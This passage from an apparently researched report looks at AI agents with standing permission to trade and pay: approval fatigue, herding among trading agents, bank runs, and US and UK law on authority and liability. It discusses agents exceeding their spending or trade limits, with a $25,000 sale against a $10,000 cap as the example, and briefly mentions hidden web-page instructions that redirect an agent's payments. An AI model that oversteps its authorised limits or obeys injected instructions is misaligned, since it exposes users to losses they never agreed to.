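If the agent had needed approval for each transfer, Pash might have noticed that this one was for 52 million tokens. But by then he might have been approving dozens of gifts a day, and could have missed it. The best evidence on how people handle such requests comes from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask permission before it runs a command.

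According to The Decoder, Anthropic found in February 2026 that new users let an agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent slightly more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent. That can work for code, which a programmer can often restore, but it works less well for trades because a market order usually fills before anyone can interrupt it.

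Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who still receive permission requests approve 97% of them. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a controlled experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests during a coding task, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

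Those testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code or money at risk, and a saver might read more carefully when his pension is at stake. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the results, because it was promoting an automated check as a replacement for manual approval. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that each extra request makes later ones less effective. In the review model for the saver's cap, a catch rate of 13.6% means only trades above about $7,400 are worth a $2 review.

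Tired users also grant broader permissions than they need. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval request. Most of those rules were so broad that they allowed practically any command. Similarly, a customer tired of confirming $50 purchases might tap "always allow", which would also authorise a $5,000 purchase.

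One answer is for the agent to request approval less often, for larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of single requests. Under this approach, the investor would approve one plan to sell $8,400 of technology shares rather than nine orders of $933. She would see the whole effect on her portfolio and could spend a minute considering it.

The argument is plausible, but the figures don't quite establish it. People may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger, and the experiment with dangerous commands didn't test plans. In a long plan, it is also easy to miss one bad step among thirty good ones. Grouping works best when all the trades follow from one decision, as the nine orders do. If a monthly plan contains unrelated trades, a short list of the unusual ones would serve the saver better.

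Automated checks can take over only some of the work. The AI judge in the *MintEval* study missed all of the strongest model's silent errors, so a check that stops obviously dangerous commands may still miss a subtly wrong trade.

### Many agents, one trigger

A permission that is safe for one person can cause trouble if a million people grant it. Whether it does depends largely on whether it triggers trades that follow a price move or go against it.

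Take a rule that sells when a price falls. Suppose each 1% fall sets off sales that push the price down by another k%. Those sales trigger more, and the total fall is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. If k is 0.5, a 1% fall becomes 2%, and if k is 0.8, it becomes 5%. If k is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until the agents have nothing left to sell or other buyers step in.

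The investor's rule normally dampens a rise in technology shares, because it sells them after they go up. If each 1% rise sets off sales that push the price down by k%, an initial 1% rise shrinks to 1 / (1 + k)%, or about 0.67% when k is 0.5. Thousands of such agents would steady the market, although traders who anticipated the sales could profit from them. But a crash outside technology also raises technology's share of a portfolio, so the agents would sell technology shares and spread the fall to them.

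Portfolios differ, so agents with the same 35% trigger wouldn't all sell on the same day. A rule such as "sell if this share drops below $100" is riskier because it takes effect for everyone at once.

AI agents have crowded into the same trades in real markets as well as in models. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in DX Terminal Pro bought a token called FEET within an hour. They couldn't communicate with each other, but each purchase raised the trading volume and price that the other agents saw, which made the token look more attractive. In the largest rush to sell, agents placed 438 sell orders for another token, typically less than ten seconds apart.

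Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. That count is less alarming given how often the agents traded. With about 300,000 transactions over 21 days in 12 tokens, the average token had about eight trades every ten minutes. In addition, 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents bought the token and others sold it.

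All these agents used the same model, which may partly explain the crowding. But sharing a model doesn't guarantee the same trade, since the Qwen models in the later test often changed their choices when they saw the same situation again. The information agents see may matter as much. DXAP showed its agents a short list of the assets with the biggest price moves and highest volumes. The third-biggest gainer, which made the list, attracted 1.75 times as many new positions as would be expected from the fourth, which didn't. A broker that showed every customer's agent the same "top movers" could unintentionally steer those agents into the same shares.

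Bank deposits carry a similar risk, but the evidence so far comes from withdrawals made by people. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw more than $100 billion within two days, after the bank announced losses and venture capital funds told their companies to move their money. AI agents with permission to move savings could react faster, and at any hour.

Agents with standing permission to move deposits could also cause a run on a healthy bank. Most past runs have hit banks that were already in trouble, but an agent told to find the best interest rate may move money out of a sound one. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in deposits and $1.5 billion in ready cash, and agents control a fifth of the deposits. If every agent is set to move its deposits when a rival raises its rate by a quarter of a point, and one does, the agents could try to withdraw $2 billion that morning.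 Deposit insurance calms people who fear losing their savings, but it doesn't discourage moving money for a better rate.

In practice, the agents would have different triggers, some accounts would have notice periods, and the bank could borrow or raise its own rate. But the bank might not anticipate the outflow, because it can't tell from an API transfer request what software made the decision. Period caps would slow the outflow. If each customer limited transfers to $5,000 a day, an agent would need ten days to move $50,000, which would give the bank time to respond and the customer time to reconsider.

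## Consent, discretion and liability in law

Suppose the investor's agent sells $25,000 of technology shares despite her limit of $10,000 per decision. The shares then rise by 10%, so the extra $15,000 of shares would have gained her $1,500. Whether she can recover that money depends on whether she authorised the sale, whether the company behind the agent owed her the duties of an investment manager, and whether the terms she accepted are enforceable. Few courts have dealt with AI agents that trade for consumers, so lawyers mostly have to reason from rules about people and simpler software.

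### Whether the user authorised the transaction

In agency law, an agent has actual authority to act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown it, that the principal wants it to. If an investor gave a human assistant a $10,000 limit, the assistant couldn't reasonably believe that she wanted a $25,000 sale. The sale might still bind her through apparent authority, which exists when a principal's own conduct leads someone else to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. Giving the assistant a password that works for orders of any size could be enough to create apparent authority.

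An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense, because a legal agent has to be a person or organisation that can owe duties and pay damages. The American Law Institute's commentary calls computer programs "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. In a 2007 tax case about software that arranged insurance, an English judge similarly held that only a person with a mind can be an agent in law.

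If the AI agent is only the investor's tool, the $25,000 sale is probably her own act, much as if she had typed the wrong number herself. A US federal statute recognises contracts made through an "electronic agent" if the software's action is legally attributable to the person bound, but it gives no test for when it is. The company that runs the software could also be her legal agent. Her limit would then matter a great deal in a dispute with that company, even if the broker could still hold her to the sale.

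A dispute in Singapore shows how a court can deal with a trade that nobody approved individually. In 2017 a fault at the crypto exchange Quoine caused programs to trade at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that Quoine had no right to reverse them. To decide whether the trader who profited had exploited a mistake, the court looked at what his programmer knew when he wrote the program, since the program did exactly what he had written. That approach could work for the investor's rule in ordinary code, but it works badly for a language model, because nobody wrote down the decision to sell $25,000.

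#### Payments in the United States

Regulation E, the federal rule that protects consumers when money is transferred electronically from their accounts, covers neither of the two main examples. *§ 1005.3 Coverage*, from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* excludes individual retirement accounts and pension accounts held in trust. Regulation E matters mainly for agents that shop or pay bills from a bank account.

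Regulation E gives consumers extra rights over "preauthorized" transfers, which they approve in advance to recur "at substantially regular intervals". If a saver lets his electricity company collect its bill each month, eCFR's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers* requires the company to get his signed or similarly authenticated authorisation and give him a copy. He can stop a payment by telling his bank at least three business days before it is due. If the amount will differ from the last one, he must get written notice at least ten days ahead, though he can agree to receive notice only when a bill falls outside a range, such as $80 to $160.

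A notice range only determines which payments a customer is told about in advance, so a $300 electricity bill above the range is still paid unless the customer stops it. The customer has only five to seven days to do so after the notice is sent. According to the CFPB's commentary, the bank is not at fault if the electricity company fails to send the notice.

An agent that buys sneakers whenever the price drops below $300 doesn't pay at regular intervals, so these rights probably don't apply to its purchases. The user therefore gets less protection for payments that are harder to predict. Widening the definition to include these purchases wouldn't fix this, because the sneakers would sell out long before a ten-day notice period ended.

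The rule on exceeding authority is harsher. If the saver gives someone his debit card and permission to spend $200, and that person spends $900, the saver is "fully liable" unless he has already told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The commentary gives family members and co-workers as examples, and the regulation defines a "person" as a human or an organisation, without mentioning software. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from the US law firm Goodwin, concludes that a user who gives credentials to an AI agent is in the same position. The saver should therefore tell his bank as soon as he withdraws the permission.

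It is less clear whether a payment is unauthorised when an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent pays him. A transfer is unauthorised if a thief obtains the card or code by fraud and uses it. In this case, the attacker never has the card, and the saver gave it to the agent that makes the payment.

Credit card users have more grounds to dispute a payment. Goodwin explains that a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes an agent that broke its limit. But the user can dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. A wire transfer or business payment, by contrast, generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it, as long as the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

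#### Payments in the United Kingdom

*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* fit standing authorisations better. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series that includes it, and the series doesn't have to follow a regular schedule. The payer can withdraw consent to the series at any time, after which future payments count as unauthorised. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. EU countries have very similar rules, because the UK regulations put an EU directive into effect.

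Consent has to take the form that the payer and the payment provider agreed on. If the saver's limit is £200 and his agent pays £900, whether he consented may therefore depend on where he set the limit. With a variable recurring payment, the £200 limit is part of the consent the bank holds, so the £900 payment falls outside it. If he gave the limit only to the agent, the bank would have received a correctly authenticated order and could argue that he authorised it. Under *Limits on the use of payment instruments and access to payment accounts*, customers and providers can agree spending limits for a card or other payment instrument, which would put the limit on the bank's records.

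Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons says the "core issue" in agent payments is when a payment exceeds the payer's authority, whether because the model made something up or because it pursued its goal too far. The regulations don't directly answer this. A separate refund right applies to payments that the recipient collects, if the payer didn't agree an exact amount and the sum is more than she could reasonably have expected. It covers an unexpectedly high phone bill, but not a payment that the agent itself sends.

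The table shows what would probably happen if an agent broke a limit in each system.

| Transaction | Where the user set the limit | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card payment | In the agent's instructions | The user bears the loss |
| US credit card payment | In the agent's instructions | The user pays, unless she can dispute the goods |
| US wire transfer | In the agent's instructions | The user bears the loss if the bank followed the security procedure |
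| UK bank payment | In the agent's instructions | Open to argument |
| UK variable recurring payment | In the consent held by the bank | The bank should reject the payment, or refund it |
| Share sale | In the agent's instructions | The sale binds the user |
| Share sale | In a setting the broker accepted | The user has a good claim against the broker |

The last two rows apply to the investor's $25,000 sale. Robinhood has no way to record her $10,000 limit for an outside agent, so it would receive an order with valid credentials and no sign of a problem. According to Miczulski's Finder article *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, Coinbase lets users set strict limits on trade size and spending. A customer who sets a limit there can at least argue that Coinbase knew about it.

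The investor would also need to object quickly. Under agency law, a principal who learns of an unauthorised transaction and behaves as though she accepts it may ratify it, which makes it binding. If she waited a month to see whether technology stocks rose or fell before complaining, a broker would have a good argument that she had ratified the trade.

### When lasting discretion makes someone a manager

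An investor can have a claim even over a sale within the authorised limit if the company behind the agent was managing her money and did it badly. Regulators have long treated accounts differently depending on who has discretion over the trades, because a customer who doesn't choose her own trades needs more protection.

#### The US rule for brokers

Under *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule of the US brokerage regulator FINRA, a broker may use discretion in a customer's account only if the customer has given prior written authorisation to one or more named individuals and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the account often to catch trading that is too large or too frequent for the customer's finances.

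The rule doesn't apply when the customer names the security and the amount and leaves only the time or price to the broker. The broker's discretion lasts only until the end of that business day, unless the customer has signed and dated a written statement extending it.

An order to "sell ten shares of this chipmaker this afternoon" fits the exception, but an order to sell 50,000 shares over three weeks fits only with the signed statement. The investor's original 35% rule doesn't fit, because it specifies neither the shares nor the amount. Her eight-clause version doesn't specify them either, but it leaves nothing to choose, so a broker could argue that running it involves no discretion, although the exception doesn't mention formulas.

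Rule 3260 applies to brokers and their staff, so it probably doesn't cover an outside agent that the investor connects herself. It could cover an agent that a broker builds, but software can't be a "stated individual", so the authorisation would have to name a human. If the agent traded every minute, that person or a supervisor might have to approve 390 orders a day. A broker can avoid these requirements only if the customer exercises the discretion, which is essentially Robinhood's position.

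#### Investment advisers

A US investment adviser is someone in the business of advising on securities for compensation, as Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) explains. Advisers generally have to register and owe their clients duties of care and loyalty. Debevoise adds that the developer of a tool that places trades for others could also count as a broker, depending on what the tool does.

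In the US, brokers don't have to register as advisers if their advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and they receive no special payment for it. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, said that unlimited discretion can never meet the "solely incidental" test. Limited discretion can, and one of the SEC's examples was trading a type of security within specific parameters set by the customer. The 35% rule is close to that example, while "keep my retirement on track" gives the agent close to unlimited discretion.

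A precise rule protects the investor better in practice, but it also makes the company running it less likely to owe her an adviser's duties. This trade-off is acceptable if the rule works as she wrote it, because she doesn't need someone else to judge whether the trades suit her. It is worse for the saver, whose agent chooses funds.

AI developers can't use the exemption for brokers. They could argue that they sell a general-purpose tool and aren't in the business of investment advice, since the same subscription also provides help with recipes and computer code. They could also point to an exclusion for publishers, which the Supreme Court applied to impersonal investment newsletters in *Lowe v. SEC* in 1985. But an agent that reads one customer's holdings and trades for her provides a much more personal service than a newsletter does.

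SEC staff have hinted at when a trading interface counts as a broker, though only for crypto securities. An interface that has no discretion and lets users control the terms of each transaction may not count as one, even if it charges a fee per trade, according to Alston & Bird's *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026). It is more likely to count if it steers users or has incentives to favour particular assets. By the same reasoning, an agent that runs a customer's formula is less likely to count as a broker than one that looks for the "strongest opportunities".

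#### Robinhood and its critics

Robinhood disclaims responsibility for outside agents and denies that its own agent is an adviser. Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, doubt that such disclaimers are enough. In a letter to the SEC with five colleagues, they ask when an agent's developer would have to register and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties. One of those duties, under Regulation Best Interest, is to make recommendations to ordinary customers that are in their best interest.

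Robinhood has the better argument about outside agents. The customer picks the agent, writes its instructions and connects it, and Robinhood may see only the orders. Requiring Robinhood to judge whether each order suits the customer would effectively abolish the ordinary online brokerage account, where customers are free to make bad trades.

Robinhood's argument is weaker for the agent in its app, which the company itself equips. If a customer asks that agent to find promising companies and it buys three, it is hard to say that she chose them, and a disclaimer doesn't change that. Debevoise writes that regulated firms have no "GenAI made me do it" defence and remain responsible for recommendations that come from a model.

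The SEC hasn't decided who counts as the adviser when an AI agent is used. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, in LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), list three candidates: the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it and the firm that licenses it to users. They think the SEC may settle the question case by case through enforcement, with years of litigation. According to JD Supra, an SEC official named Daly has also asked whether using a model would require registration as an adviser.

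#### Portfolio management in the UK and EU

In the UK, a business that manages other people's investments at its own discretion needs FCA authorisation. It must then learn about each client's finances, experience and goals, and check that its decisions are suitable. EU law defines portfolio management as managing portfolios client by client, with discretion, under mandates from those clients.

The closest precedent is copy trading, in which software automatically repeats another trader's deals in a customer's account. The FCA and the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, both treat this as portfolio or investment management if the customer doesn't have to do anything for each trade. An agent that picks shares and buys them overnight looks quite similar. If the customer approves each trade, the service looks more like advice, which is also a regulated activity when it concerns particular investments.

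The 35% rule is a harder case than copy trading, in which someone other than the customer decides what to buy. A program that runs the eight clauses only carries out her decisions, so a UK provider could run the precise rule without managing her investments. The provider would probably need permission to run the vague one.

If a firm manages investments without regulatory authorisation, it can't enforce the agreement against the customer, who can recover her money and compensation for her losses. This could help a UK customer of an AI developer more than any claim about the agent's mistakes. But she would have to show that the developer was managing her investments, not just supplying a tool she used to manage them herself. Mills warns that general-purpose AI tools could shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight, because UK regulation depends on the activity a firm carries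 out.

#### Workplace retirement plans

The rules are stricter if the saver's account is part of an employer's plan. Under ERISA, the US law on workplace benefit plans, anyone who has discretion over a plan's investments, or advises on them for a fee, is a fiduciary. A fiduciary must act prudently and solely in the interests of the plan's members, and is personally liable for losses caused by a breach. Whether a company is a fiduciary depends on what it does, whatever its terms call it. ERISA also voids terms that relieve a fiduciary of this responsibility.

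A company whose agent chooses the saver's funds could therefore be a fiduciary even if the saver had accepted "all risk". It would also face strict limits on conflicts of interest, so it couldn't simply steer him towards funds that paid it a commission.

Many US retirement plans let members choose their own funds, and the employer generally isn't liable for losses that result from a member's own choices. It is unclear whether a switch by an AI agent counts as the member's choice. There is a good case that it does if the member set a formula, but a weak one if he told the agent to use its judgement. ERISA provides for an outside investment manager, but this must be a registered adviser, a bank or an insurer that accepts fiduciary status in writing. A general AI developer is none of these, so an employer has good reason to refuse its agent access to the plan.

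UK pension trustees can likewise delegate investment decisions to an authorised manager, and the law doesn't let them exclude liability for carelessness in investing. This rule protects savers when trustees or their managers choose the investments. It helps a saver much less if his own agent moves him between reasonable funds at the wrong time.

### Who bears the loss

The user normally bears a trading loss at first, because it appears in her account. To recover it, she has to find someone who broke a duty to her, and her chances depend on what went wrong.

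| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss | The user's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted trade lost money | User | None, unless someone owed her advice or management |
| An outside agent broke a limit the broker never saw | User | The developer failed to provide the service it promised |
| The broker accepted a limit, then let a larger order through | Broker | The broker broke its own agreement |
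| The broker's own agent chose unsuitable shares | Disputed | The broker recommended or managed the investments |
| Hidden text in a web page made an outside agent buy a worthless token | User | The developer failed to take reasonable precautions |

Even an investor with a strong claim may recover only part of her loss. In the $25,000 example, the investor had authorised a sale of up to $10,000, so she would probably recover at most the $1,500 that the other $15,000 of shares would have gained. If she had moved the $15,000 from those shares into a bond fund that rose 2%, the broker or developer could argue that she had lost only $1,200.

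Permissions rarely cover every circumstance, and users and providers are most likely to disagree about the ones left out. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the user's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could argue that any reasonable person would have assumed the ticket had to be usable. No statute settles such disputes, so the result depends on "what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist". A signed mandate helps to show what the user said, but it does not help with terms that nobody wrote down.

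Payment networks have begun to require better records. Visa's rules require companies that let users pay through agents to register, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep details of each transaction. Goodwin notes that following these rules can protect a company from the network's fines but not from claims by its customers.

#### Terms that put everything on the user

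Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes all risk for her agent's trades. US securities laws void any agreement to give up their protection, so such a term can't waive a duty they impose. If Robinhood's own agent made a recommendation, Robinhood would have to meet the best-interest standard, whatever the customer had agreed to.

But a statement that the agent doesn't give recommendations is a factual claim, not a waiver. If it is true, the customer has no such duty to rely on. The term is therefore weaker the more Robinhood was involved, so it protects the company most when the customer used an outside agent and least when Robinhood's own agent picked the shares.

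UK consumers have broader protection. A business can't exclude its duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill, and an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. The FCA's rules also prevent authorised firms from excluding their regulatory duties to clients. A customer would still have to prove carelessness, which is difficult when language models are known to make mistakes sometimes. She would have a better case if the provider knew about a particular fault, or had left out an inexpensive check such as a program that enforced the limit she had set.

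Claims against AI developers are harder in most places. Developers' terms often limit damages, and US courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. But it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover losses from a bad trade.

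A contract's terms can't settle who is responsible to a regulator. According to LexBlog, Robinhood's terms suggest that the user is responsible for any legal violation by her agent, but that contract doesn't bind a prosecutor. US law prohibits spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they fill. If an agent placed and cancelled orders in that pattern on its own, it is unclear who would have had the required intent. A user who knew about the pattern and let it continue would be in a much weaker legal position than one who didn't know about it.

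### Where reform stands

#### United States

FINRA has issued warnings but no new rules for agents. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) added a section on generative AI, and *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by FINRA executive Ruppert, repeated the report's main concerns. One is that agents may act beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority". For example, an agent that sells $25,000 of investments when its limit is $10,000 exceeds its actual scope, while one that stays within the limit but moves the proceeds into a fund full of technology companies may exceed only the intended scope.

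FINRA published its next annual report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The FINRA report's suggested safeguards include detailed logs, clear authority to shut agents down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes. If the last of these applied to customers' agents, it would rule out the products that Robinhood and others launched this year. FINRA presumably meant the agents that firms use for their own work, but brokers still lack clear guidance from it on agents their customers bring.

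Foster, Sherman and their colleagues put 13 questions to the SEC in their letter of 23 June. They asked whether the SEC had approved agentic trading before its launch, and whether it had required or recommended safeguards such as order-size limits, trade approvals and transaction logs. They also asked whether Congress needed to give the SEC more power. They urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal, which it withdrew in 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' software.

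The lawmakers asked the SEC to answer by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, reports no public reply as of 13 August, and none appears to have followed. This isn't very surprising, since the signatories belong to the minority party and the letter has no legal force. The SEC may also have replied privately.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, had already given a partial answer in May when, according to the blog, he said that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. That works well for a broker's own agent, but the blog points out that it leaves unclear who "deploys" an agent when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects the two. Atkins seems unlikely to rush into new rules. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets,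 and Regulatory Flexibility*, he warned that an SEC that is "too slow, too rigid" can suffocate innovation.

#### United Kingdom

Mills concludes that the UK's overall framework is sound and that firms mainly want to know how existing rules apply to AI. Three of the review's seven priority recommendations bear directly on standing authorisations. One is that the FCA should secure and adapt the boundary of what it regulates, which could determine whether a general-purpose agent that manages someone's savings needs authorisation. Another is that the FCA should monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its rules accordingly. The third is that it should lay the foundations for agentic finance, which its planned framework would do in part. The FCA's board and executives decide which recommendations to follow.

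Payment law may change sooner. HM Treasury opened a consultation on 14 July 2026 that covers consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments by agents, according to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services*. Pinsent Masons reports that the government wants industry to lead on technical standards but is open to legislation where it would provide clarity.

HM Treasury's consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). Buckingham Capital Consulting's *UK payment services regulation 2026* (2026) reported that month that nothing had yet changed for firms. The government plans new regulations on open banking by the end of 2026, and the consultation proposes a right of access for companies that offer variable recurring payments. Wider access would let more users put their limits in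 a consent that the bank holds, but it wouldn't settle who pays when an agent breaks a limit that the bank never saw. A new liability rule would have to place that loss on either the user, who wrote the limit, or the agent's provider, which was better placed to enforce it.
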